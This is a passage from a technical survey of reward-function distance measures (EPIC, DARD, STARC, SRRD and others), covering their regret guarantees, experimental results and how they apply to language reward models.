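Both alternatives, ERC and NPEC, failed on PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One test compared a sparse reward, which is 1 near the origin, with a shaped version of it. The correct distance is 0. EPIC gave less than 0.001, while ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58. ERC's error came from the random start states and NPEC's from imperfect optimisation. Even after NPEC had run for more than eight hours, its confidence intervals were as wide as 0.32.

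ERC detected a similarity between rewards that EPIC missed. In Hopper, Gleave and colleagues compared rewards for running with rewards for backflips, each in a forward and a backward version. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, which is the distance between uncorrelated rewards. ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction. Rewards can be uncorrelated on single transitions and still tend to favour the same episodes, so ERC can be a useful second measure where start states are fixed.

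### Learned rewards in a maze

The comparisons so far used hand-written rewards. Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC on trained reward models in PointMaze, where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four models on synthetic data generated from the true reward. One learned from numerical reward labels and one from preferences between short stretches of behaviour. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward model to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a policy's while training the policy to behave like the expert. One of these took only states as input, and the other also took actions.

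They then trained new policies on each reward and scored those policies by the true reward, both in the original maze and in a variant with the wall moved. In the variant, a policy from the original maze runs into the wall. The distances below use transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
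|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Reward models with low distances tended to produce good policies in both mazes, although none had been trained on the altered one. Distance also tracked the loss in true return during reward model training. But the final results form two clusters, so they are much better evidence that EPIC can distinguish good reward models from bad ones than that it can rank the good ones. In the altered maze, policies trained on the preference model did better than those trained on the label model, even though the label model's distance was half as large. They also did better than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned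 reward was easier to optimise.

The AIRL reward models failed even though the policies trained alongside them did well. Those policies earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as good as training on the true reward, so anyone who judged the reward models by them would have approved both. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable on the transitions those policies made but wrong on the different transitions a new policy tries as it learns from scratch. EPIC gave both models large distances before anyone trained a new policy.

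Each model's EPIC distance changed by less than a factor of two, and the ranking of the four models stayed the same, whether the coverage distribution came from a random policy, an expert or the mixture. By contrast, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the states-only AIRL model as for the preference model under random behaviour, but only twice as large under expert behaviour. For ERC the ratios were 22 and 1.5.

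This stability did not hold when Gleave and colleagues confined the agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The label model's distance rose to 0.71, matching that of the states-only AIRL model. The true reward probably varied so little inside the square that small errors dominated the correlation.

### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward except near one state, where it is higher than at the goal. That state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall and off the expert's route. Policies trained on Mirage got a true return of −30.4, as bad as those trained on the worst learned reward.

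| Source of transitions | EPIC distance of Mirage from true reward |
|---|---|
| Expert policy | 0.00005 |
| Random policy | 0.017 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

Under expert coverage, Mirage's estimated distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. Under random coverage, Mirage's estimated distance was still lower than that of all four learned models. Mirage was detectable as a bad reward only under the mixture.

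The mixture succeeded because it switched between the two policies during an episode, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. The expert's moves took the agent around the wall, and the random moves then took it off the direct path to the goal. Pooling transitions from separate runs of the two policies would probably have missed the mirage, since neither policy often reaches it alone.

Sampling more broadly doesn't solve the problem by itself either. When Gleave and colleagues sampled states and next states independently, the distance was again only 0.00006. Most of the sampled transitions were physically impossible, and hardly any fell near the mirage. They advise covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out impossible ones.

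Even a set of plausible transitions can leave out the ones that matter most. Training pushes a policy towards high rewards, so the policy can reach an error that ordinary behaviour almost never does. A small EPIC distance is evidence about the transitions compared, but little evidence about those an optimiser might reach next. Gleave and colleagues make the same point about any test that treats a reward model as a black box, including training a policy and observing its behaviour. Their proof that a small distance limits regret therefore assumes that the coverage distribution gives enough weight to the transitions made by the optimal policies for both rewards. Later work criticises the bound on other grounds.

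### Does a small distance predict successful training?

Later results are mixed. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP, a family of models that measure how well an image matches a text, to reward a simulated humanoid for kneeling. The EPIC distance between the CLIP rewards and human labels of kneeling fell smoothly as model size increased. But policies trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained with the largest always did. The distance correctly tracked the improvement in the reward, but it didn't indicate how large a model was needed for success.

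In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VLM reward models to reflect the task's structure, for example by giving mirror-image positions the same reward. Fine-tuning reduced the models' EPIC distance from the true reward in all four environments, from 0.43 to 0.28 in a pole-balancing task and by less in the others. Policies also learned faster with the fine-tuned models.

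*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found no such link. It tested systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains policies on it and revises it based on the results. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from four systems had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from each task's reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Within a task, however, distance and benchmark score were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated locomotion and control tasks.

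This conflicts with the maze results less than it seems to. All the systems' rewards were much closer to the reference than chance, so the study mostly compared decent rewards with one another, and the maze results were also weak for such comparisons. The transitions came from a competent policy, which is the kind of coverage that missed Mirage. The robot-arm benchmark also counts successes, so the reference reward is just one way to teach the task, and a reward far from it can still work well. EPIC measures distance from a particular reward function, so it is the right measure only if one wants that function.

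### Choosing the most readable equivalent reward

An EPIC distance measures how much two rewards differ but not where, and it can't show whether a learned reward is right when there is no trusted reward to compare it with. A person could inspect the learned reward, but shaping can make even a simple reward unreadable. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave make rewards easier to read by searching for the potential that, when added, gives the simplest equivalent reward. EPIC instead picks a representative of the equivalent rewards with a fixed formula.

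They tried two definitions of simple. A sparse reward is close to zero on most transitions, so they minimised the average size of the reward, or the average logarithm of 1 plus that size. A smooth reward changes little from one step to the next, so they minimised the average change between consecutive rewards. In larger environments, a small neural network represents the potential and gradient descent adjusts it. The method only needs the reward model's outputs, so it works however the model was built.

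Jenner and Gleave tested preprocessing on a 10 × 10 grid where the original reward was 1 at a goal in the corner and 0 elsewhere. They added either shaping based on distance from the goal or random shaping that made a plot of the rewards look like noise. In both cases, preprocessing recovered something close to the original reward.

The simplest version of a reward may not be the one its designer wrote. In the two-state example, the equivalent reward with the smallest average size gives −0.53 for staying in A, 0.53 for staying in B, and 0 for either move. It looks quite different from the original "1 for entering B", but it is as faithful and arguably as easy to read. Jenner and colleagues propose another representative, the reward whose divergence is zero, by analogy with divergence in physics, which measures net flow out of a point.

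Learned rewards were harder to clean up. On the grid, reward models trained from preferences stayed noisy after preprocessing, and the rewards learned by AIRL differed from the true reward even more. In mountain car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, preprocessing made the learned rewards much simpler but still left noise. The same procedure had cleaned up shaped versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards.

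This search is less suitable for measuring distance than EPIC's formula. Two equivalent rewards might have several equally simple versions, or the optimiser might stop at different ones, as happened with NPEC. The readable version can also mislead about training. Shaping affects how easily an algorithm finds the best policy, so a policy trained on the original reward may behave differently from what the simplified plot suggests.

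## What a reward distance guarantees: DARD, STARC and later measures

A small reward distance is reassuring only if it limits regret, the return lost under one reward function when a policy optimises another. Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC does limit it. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for reward R_B instead of the best policy for R_A. Its regret under R_A is then at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ),

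where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ is the size of the reward function, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared rewards. K describes the coverage distribution. At every time step, neither optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution contains it. If the coverage distribution nearly omits a transition that one of the policies often makes, K is enormous and the bound says almost nothing.

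Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and a uniform coverage distribution, K can be as high as 400. If γ is 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1, then ‖R_A‖ is 20 and the bound is 1,280,000 × D. Returns in this environment lie between −10 and 10, so regret can't exceed 20, and the bound adds information only when D is below about 0.000016. Even if K were 1, its best possible value, D would have to be below about 0.006. The theorem establishes that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is of little use for estimating regret at the distances people measure in practice.

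A second version covers continuous spaces, provided that the rewards don't change too abruptly. It replaces K with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses EPIC distance to regularise learned rewards, relies on this version for its own regret bound.

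### Soundness and completeness

In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, including Gleave, objected to the term ‖R_A‖. Losing 1 unit of return is trivial if policies' returns range from 0 to 1,000, but it is the largest possible loss if they range from 0 to 1. ‖R_A‖, the size of the reward function, doesn't distinguish these cases because it includes rewards that no policy can influence.

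Suppose an environment has two states, X and Y, and two actions, left and right. Whatever the agent does, the next state is X or Y with equal probability. Reward R₁ gives 1 for going left and −1 for going right. It also adds 1,000 if the next state is X and subtracts 1,000 if it is Y. R₂ is the same except that it gives −1 for left and 1 for right. The 1,000-point terms average to zero under every policy, so only the choice of action affects the expected return. The best policy for R₂ always goes right, which is the worst policy under R₁. At γ = 0.9, its expected return under R₁ is −10, while the best policy's is 10.

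With uniform coverage, the EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0.001, because the shared term of 1,000 dominates the correlation. EPIC's bound still holds, but it allows a regret of about 900 in an environment where regret cannot exceed 20. Replacing 1,000 with a million would shrink the distance to 0.000001 without changing the regret.

Skalse and colleagues therefore measure regret against the range of achievable returns. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under R₁, and let range₁ be the highest value of J₁ minus the lowest. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

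J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂).

This covers every switch between policies that R₂ would approve, including one partway through training, whereas the theorem of Gleave and colleagues covers only optimal policies. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one approved switch has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂).

A small value of a sound distance ensures low regret, and the reverse also holds if the distance is complete. A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards that each give every policy the same expected return.

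EPIC is not sound, since the regret in the example is 100% of the range however small the distance becomes. It isn't complete either. Let R₃ be R₁ with the signs of the two 1,000s swapped. R₁ and R₃ rank all policies identically, but their EPIC distance is close to the maximum of 1.

EPIC can fairly be defended on the example of R₁ and R₃, because they would disagree if the agent could choose its next state, and EPIC is meant to hold across environments. But Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC also gives a positive distance to some rewards that rank policies identically in every environment, such as the earlier pair that give 1 and 0.5 for staying and moving, in opposite orders. In EPIC's favour, they also proved that a bound using the size of the reward holds for every approved switch, with the same constant in all environments.

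A distance has to use the environment's dynamics to be complete, and so to have both properties. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, regret can be zero for any pair of rewards. This requires rewards that don't depend on the action, unlike those in the example.

### DARD

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses the dynamics for a different purpose. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, wanted to avoid EPIC's queries about impossible transitions, on which learned rewards are often inaccurate. DARD's canonical reward is

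R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where A is a random action, S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, because the potentials of S′ and S″ each enter twice with opposite signs. As in EPIC, the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards is the final result.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, where a simulated robot arm must touch a target. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from random behaviour, then trained policies on each reward and recorded the policies' return under the true reward.

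| Reward | Bouncing Balls: DARD | EPIC | Return | Reacher: DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from labels on randomly paired states | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

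EPIC works well for the model trained on randomly paired states, because its training data included the kind of transition on which EPIC compares rewards. For the ordinary label model, EPIC gives large distances, although policies trained on that model do as well as those trained on the true reward. In Reacher, EPIC even places the preference model closer to the true reward than the label model is. DARD orders the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 don't indicate that one model would produce good policies and the other would fail. The Bouncing Balls results are also close to a worst case for EPIC, because the models' inputs included the squared distance between s and s′, which takes extreme values on impossible jumps.

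DARD gave similar results when a neural network predicted the next states, provided the network was accurate. DARD is unsuitable where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with short time steps. The reward differences it depends on are then so small that noise in the reward model can exceed them.

Skalse and colleagues raise further objections to DARD. Its last term depends on s and s′ jointly, which a shaping term can't do, so the canonical reward may not rank policies as the original does. Impossible transitions can also affect the distance. In their counterexample, the agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle, whatever actions it takes. The rewards R₁ and R₂ are both zero on every possible transition, but on the impossible ones R₁ is 1 for the first action and R₂ is 1 for the second. Every policy has zero return under both rewards, so the rewards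 are equivalent, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

This counterexample works only if the coverage distribution contains impossible transitions, because both canonical rewards are zero on the transitions that can occur. But a fork causes the same problem without that assumption. Suppose s leads to x or y depending on the action, x always leads to u, and y always leads to v. To canonicalise the possible move from s to x, DARD averages over rewards for going from x to u and from y to u, even though y never leads to u. A reward of a million for that impossible move would distort the result.

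Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD. In the left-right example, DARD gives the same distance as EPIC, 0.001, because every transition there is possible and DARD removes only shaping. This means DARD isn't sound either.

### Building a STARC distance

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and is a family of distances. Each has three steps.

**Canonicalise.** Choose any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward R. Then replace R with

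c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

averaging over the next states S′ that action a can lead to. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Skalse and colleagues call this Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. The average over next states removes S′-redistribution, and the value function removes shaping, because shaping with Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s).

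Suppose the agent in the earlier two-state example, where entering B gives a reward of 1, can choose its next state freely. A random policy has value 5 from either state, so the canonical reward for moving from A to B is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5. In the shaped version, the same move has reward −8, and the random policy has value 5 from A and 15 from B. The canonical reward is again 0.5, since −8 + 0.9 × 15 − 5 = 0.5.

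**Normalisation** divides the canonical reward by its size, so that scale no longer matters. The size can be any norm, such as the root of the sum of squares (L2), the sum of absolute values (L1), the largest absolute value (L∞) or the range of achievable returns. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.

The **measure** step computes the distance between the two normalised rewards, again with any norm. If this step and the normalisation step both use L2, the distance between two nonzero rewards lies between 0 and 2.

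In the left-right example, VAL turns R₁ into 1 for left and −1 for right, and the 1,000s disappear.

| Pair | Regret, as a share of the range | EPIC distance (0 to 1) | STARC distance (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ and R₂ | 100% | 0.001 | 2 |
| R₁ and R₃ | 0% | almost 1 | 0 |

Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that it is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. The guarantee applies to one environment, so two rewards with a STARC distance of zero in a training environment may rank policies differently in a deployment environment with different dynamics. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used, which is sensible if that environment can be sampled.

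### The angle between two rewards

These distances bound regret both above and below for a geometric reason. As in the argument for the policy-ordering theorem, a policy's expected return is linear in its discounted transition counts. The counts for all policies form a solid with flat faces. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, this solid has 30 dimensions, while the space of reward functions that contains it has 400.

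A reward function is a vector in the large space, and returns increase in the direction it points. Only its projection onto the solid's 30 dimensions affects which policy does better. Shaping and S′-redistribution change only the vector's component in the other 370 dimensions, so canonicalising amounts to discarding that component. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if their projections point in the same direction, and in reverse order if the projections point in opposite directions.

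When the angle θ between the projections is small, any step that doesn't lower the return under R₂ can lower the return under R₁ only slightly, which gives the upper bound on regret. The lower bound holds because the solid has some thickness in all of its dimensions, so it contains a small ball. When θ isn't zero, one can cross the ball in a direction that leaves the return under R₂ unchanged but lowers it under R₁. For θ up to a right angle, this loss is proportional to sin θ.

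One canonicalisation is the perpendicular projection. With this projection and the L2 norm in the other two steps, the STARC distance is 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the projected rewards. The EPIC distance is sin(θ/2), but its θ is the angle between rewards that still include the directions S′-redistribution affects. This is why R₁ and R₂ are almost parallel under EPIC.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that all sound and complete distances are equivalent up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete, L × d₁ is at most the worst-case regret as a share of the range. If d₂ is sound, that share is at most U × d₂. So d₁ can't exceed (U/L) × d₂, and swapping the two distances gives the reverse bound. They conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC significantly.

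That conclusion is stronger than what the theorem proves. The constants depend on the environment and can be large. Two distances that are always within a factor of five of each other can still disagree about which of two reward models is closer to the true reward, and that is often what people want to know in practice.

### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and random pairs of rewards for each. Because two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, the researchers also moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 steps to get a range of similarities. For each of the resulting 49,152 comparisons, they found the optimal policy for each reward and computed the regret of swapping the two policies, as a share of the range of achievable returns. They correlated this regret with 223 measures, most of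 which combine a canonicalisation with two norms.

| Canonicalisation | L2 for both steps | L1, then weighted L1 | Weighted L∞, then L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.515 | −0.046 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.819 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.816 |

Weighted norms count each transition in proportion to its probability, so impossible transitions get zero weight. EPIC probably drops to 0.052 because the normalisation ignores impossible transitions, but the distance then takes the single largest difference, which may well lie on one of them. VAL avoids this problem because its canonical reward is the same for every next state.

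VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of norms, but the choice of norm matters about as much as the choice of canonicalisation. DARD with L1 norms had a slightly higher correlation (0.861) than VAL with L2 norms (0.856). The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that doesn't average over next states and is therefore not a STARC distance. Correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 among the STARC distances, which are equivalent in theory.

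The 49,152 comparisons come from only 192 environments, so they are far from independent. The test also used optimal policies, while soundness and completeness concern the worst approved switch between any two policies. The results support STARC as a practical measure but don't test its theorems directly.

### When an exact invariance fails in practice

Everything can be calculated exactly in those small environments, but Reacher has continuous states, so Skalse and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the value function and estimated the norms from samples. They compared the true reward with four other rewards.

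| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Extra, less important target | small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| True reward multiplied by −1 | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward, so its distance should be zero. The estimate for the negated reward is also wrong, because it is too small. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards explains both errors. It pushes the two arrows towards a right angle, where the distance is 1.41, whether they started out parallel or opposite. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive, but that can't be the whole explanation because it doesn't account for the estimate that is too small.

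Such noise can come from errors in the value network. If the network's value for each state is wrong by e(s), the canonical reward is wrong by γE[e(S′)] − e(s), which is a shaping term with e as its potential, averaged over next states. A shaped copy of a reward has a different value function, so the network makes different errors on it. The two canonical rewards then differ, although they would match if the values were exact.

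Missing data does similar damage to EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues took a reward of 1 for every transition among eight states and added random shaping 1,000 times. The canonical reward for any transition should be zero each time, and it was when the data included every transition. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. EPIC's estimate divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so the potentials of the missing ones drop out of the averages and the remaining potentials don't cancel.

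A developer can measure this kind of error by shaping a reward at random and estimating its distance from the original. In Reacher, the estimate would be 0.90, even though the two rewards are equivalent.

### A distance for sparse data

Nyanhongo and colleagues designed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for datasets that contain only a small share of the conceivable transitions. Its canonical reward is

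R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s′ in the data, and S₂ contains those that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states in the data, and S₄ all the next states. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first four terms resemble EPIC's, but each average covers only states that follow one another. The potentials in these averages don't cancel because the averages run over different sets of states, so the last four terms remove the potentials that remain. Only the final two terms use transitions that the data may lack, and the data probably contain at least some of them.

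If the data lack only transitions of this mismatched kind, the leftover shaping is at most M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. These bounds somewhat overstate SRRD's advantage, because the calculation divides the leftover by a ceiling that grows with the number of terms, and SRRD has eight terms while the others have four.

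The experiments are more persuasive. On a 20 × 20 grid where the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the data covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions. On this data, EPIC was barely better than correlation without canonicalisation at recognising shaped copies of a reward, while SRRD gave much smaller distances between them.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify agents. They computed reward functions from the behaviour of different agents, then attributed each new reward function to the agent whose known rewards were closest. They tested this in seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. Average accuracy over the 28 combinations was 73.6% for SRRD, 70.0% for DARD, 69.9% for EPIC and 67.3% without canonicalisation. The gain was clearest for hand-specified rewards, some of which the team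 had shaped.

SRRD needs a lot of computation. With two batches of 4,096 samples, the size used for EPIC, the number of reward evaluations could grow from about 17 million to tens of billions. Nyanhongo and colleagues criticise STARC for needing a value function, since estimating one can take as much computation as the policy training that these distances are meant to avoid. They prove that regret goes to zero as SRRD does, but SRRD doesn't remove S′-redistribution, and it too gives a distance of 0.001 between R₁ and R₂ in the left-right example.

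### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

To check a learned reward, all these distances need a trusted reward function as a reference. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's ranking of behaviours instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation between the person's ranking and the ranking by return:

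(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for reversed rankings.

In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without the gamble, the coefficient would have been 1, because the reward puts the three certain outcomes in the right order. A ranking that includes gambles therefore reveals errors in the sizes of rewards as well as in their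 order.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that shaping never changes the coefficient if and only if the two behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of start states. Otherwise shaping can raise one behaviour's return without raising the other's.

In a test of the coefficient, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world where an agent must eat and drink. With only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, they picked the reward function that trained better policies 65% of the time. When they also saw each reward function's coefficient, this rose to 93%, and their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long, but that difference was not statistically significant and leaves out the time needed to produce a ranking.

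The study is small, and it was easy for the coefficient to help because Muslimani and colleagues took the "expert" ranking from the same measure they used to judge the trained policies. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes, and the coefficient would reflect them.

### What the distances become for response scores

For language reward models, most differences between these distances disappear. V is the prompt's average score under the chosen policy, so VAL subtracts that average from each score, as EPIC and DARD do. All three agree if they average over the same responses. S′-redistribution, which makes EPIC unsound, has no effect on response scores.

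Muslimani and colleagues leave language models out of their scope, but their coefficient also corresponds to a familiar measure here, pairwise accuracy. Two responses to one prompt share a start state, so prompt offsets can't affect the coefficient. If there are no ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the 93.5% accuracy of Skywork's model on Nadaf's easy pairs corresponds to a coefficient of 0.87.

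Nyanhongo and colleagues mention language models as future work and suggest separate distances for criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning. Anyone who tries this will also have to decide how to weigh prompts against one another. Suppose model A scores two responses to each of two prompts 0.5 and −0.5. Model B gives the same scores on the second prompt but 5 and −5 on the first. Both models give the higher score to the same response on each prompt, but their STARC distance with L2 norms is 0.67, because B's score gap is ten times as large on the first prompt as on the second. That difference matters when training has to trade one prompt off against another, but not to a developer who only picks the best response to each.

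## What comparisons of language reward models have shown

Suppose a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best response to each prompt. Adding an offset to the scores, multiplying them by a positive number or applying any other increasing function doesn't change which response wins, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. A change of basis doesn't affect the scores at all. So if two reward models pick different responses, neither rescaling the scores nor changing the basis can remove the disagreement.

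### Equal accuracy, different choices

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models built from T5, a family of language models that are small by current standards. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

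The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on an assistant's replies (standard deviation 0.6 points). But when they chose the best of 16 new responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks. Two unrelated models would disagree 94% of the time, so these models still had a good deal in common. A disagreement may also make little difference to the quality of the chosen response, because the two best responses may be almost equally good.

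Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also checked how the other reward models scored each winner. Models from the same pretraining run scored it lower than the model that had chosen it, and models from other runs scored it much lower still. Averages of raw scores usually depend on each model's offset, but this comparison largely avoids that problem because every model can score its own winners, those of the four other models from its pretraining run, and those of the 20 models from other runs. If each average weights the scoring models equally, adding a constant to one model's scores shifts all three averages by the same amount. Rescaling one model's scores can change the size of the gaps between the averages, but it can't reverse the direction of a gap within that model's own scores.

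Disagreement also grew as a policy trained on one of the reward models. At intervals during training, the team sampled five summaries per prompt and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. This correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower for reward models from different pretraining runs. Differences in offset and scale don't affect it, because each prompt's summaries are ranked separately. But part of the fall may simply be because training tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and small errors can reorder five nearly equal scores.

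### Ten heads on one frozen network

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports variances of 3 to 14, which are harder to interpret because they come from raw scores. Its ten reward models, which it describes as independently trained, share one network and differ only in their reward heads. The researchers trained one Gemma-based reward model with 2 billion parameters on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then attached nine more reward heads, froze the network and trained only the heads. For each preferred response in four sets of benchmark pairs, they computed the variance of the ten scores without centring or rescaling them.

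Offsets alone could produce the whole reported range of variances. If all ten heads gave a response the same score, adding 1.9 to five of the scores and subtracting 1.9 from the other five would produce a sample variance of 4.0. Offsets of 3.55 would produce 14.0. No head's preferences change if its offset is the same for every response to the prompt.

To check for this, the study also plots the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which offsets can't affect. This variance is well above zero, so the heads differ by more than offsets. The researchers conclude that the heads learned meaningfully different preferences, but that doesn't follow, because differences in scale would also produce variance. Suppose the preferred response is 2 points ahead under five heads and 6 points ahead under the other five. The variance of the difference is 4.4, although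 all ten heads prefer the same response. The share of pairs on which the heads choose different winners would be a better measure of disagreement, since neither offsets nor scale affect it.

The training method also makes large offsets plausible. The ten heads have 20,480 trainable weights, or 2,048 each, which is the length of the hidden state. The heads therefore have no bias terms, and any offset must come from the weights. The Bradley-Terry loss trains a head only through the difference between two responses' hidden states. It gives no direct training signal about what the responses to a prompt have in common, so a head's random starting weights can keep affecting the scores of all those responses.

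These starting weights may matter a lot. The learning rate was 0.00001 and decayed over 2,060 steps, so Adam would typically move a weight by no more than about 0.01. Starting weights are commonly drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the added heads started that way, and the hidden state's entries had a typical size of 2.2, the starting weights alone would give a variance of about 4. Some of that variance would come from offsets between the heads' rewards and some from real disagreement about responses, but that disagreement would be due more to the random starting weights than to the preference data.

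To make training more cautious, the study multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting policy by the variance of the response's score. Of 80 GPT-2 policies trained this way, 5% ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of those trained with an ordinary penalty. But the ordinary penalty had a weight of 1, while the variances averaged more than 4 on the benchmark pairs, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty on all responses. A comparison with a constant weight of 4 would help separate this effect from that of varying the penalty by response.

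Testing for invariance also reveals an error in the study's theory. According to one theorem, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀ exp(r/βσ²),

where π₀ is its original probability, r its average score, σ² the variance and β a constant. Suppose β is 1 and two responses both have an average score of 1, with variances of 1 and 2. The exponents are 1 and 0.5, so the formula favours the first response. If we subtract 10 from every score for the prompt, the exponents become −9 and −4.5, and the formula strongly favours the second. But this subtraction lowers the expected reward of every policy equally, so it can't change which policy is best. The correct solution is

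π = π₀ exp((r − ν)/βσ² − 1),

where ν is a number for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting 10 from every r lowers ν by 10 as well, and the policy stays the same. The training runs optimise the objective directly, so this error doesn't affect them. But giving different heads different offsets would, because it changes σ² and with it the strength of the penalty.

### Words as common coordinates

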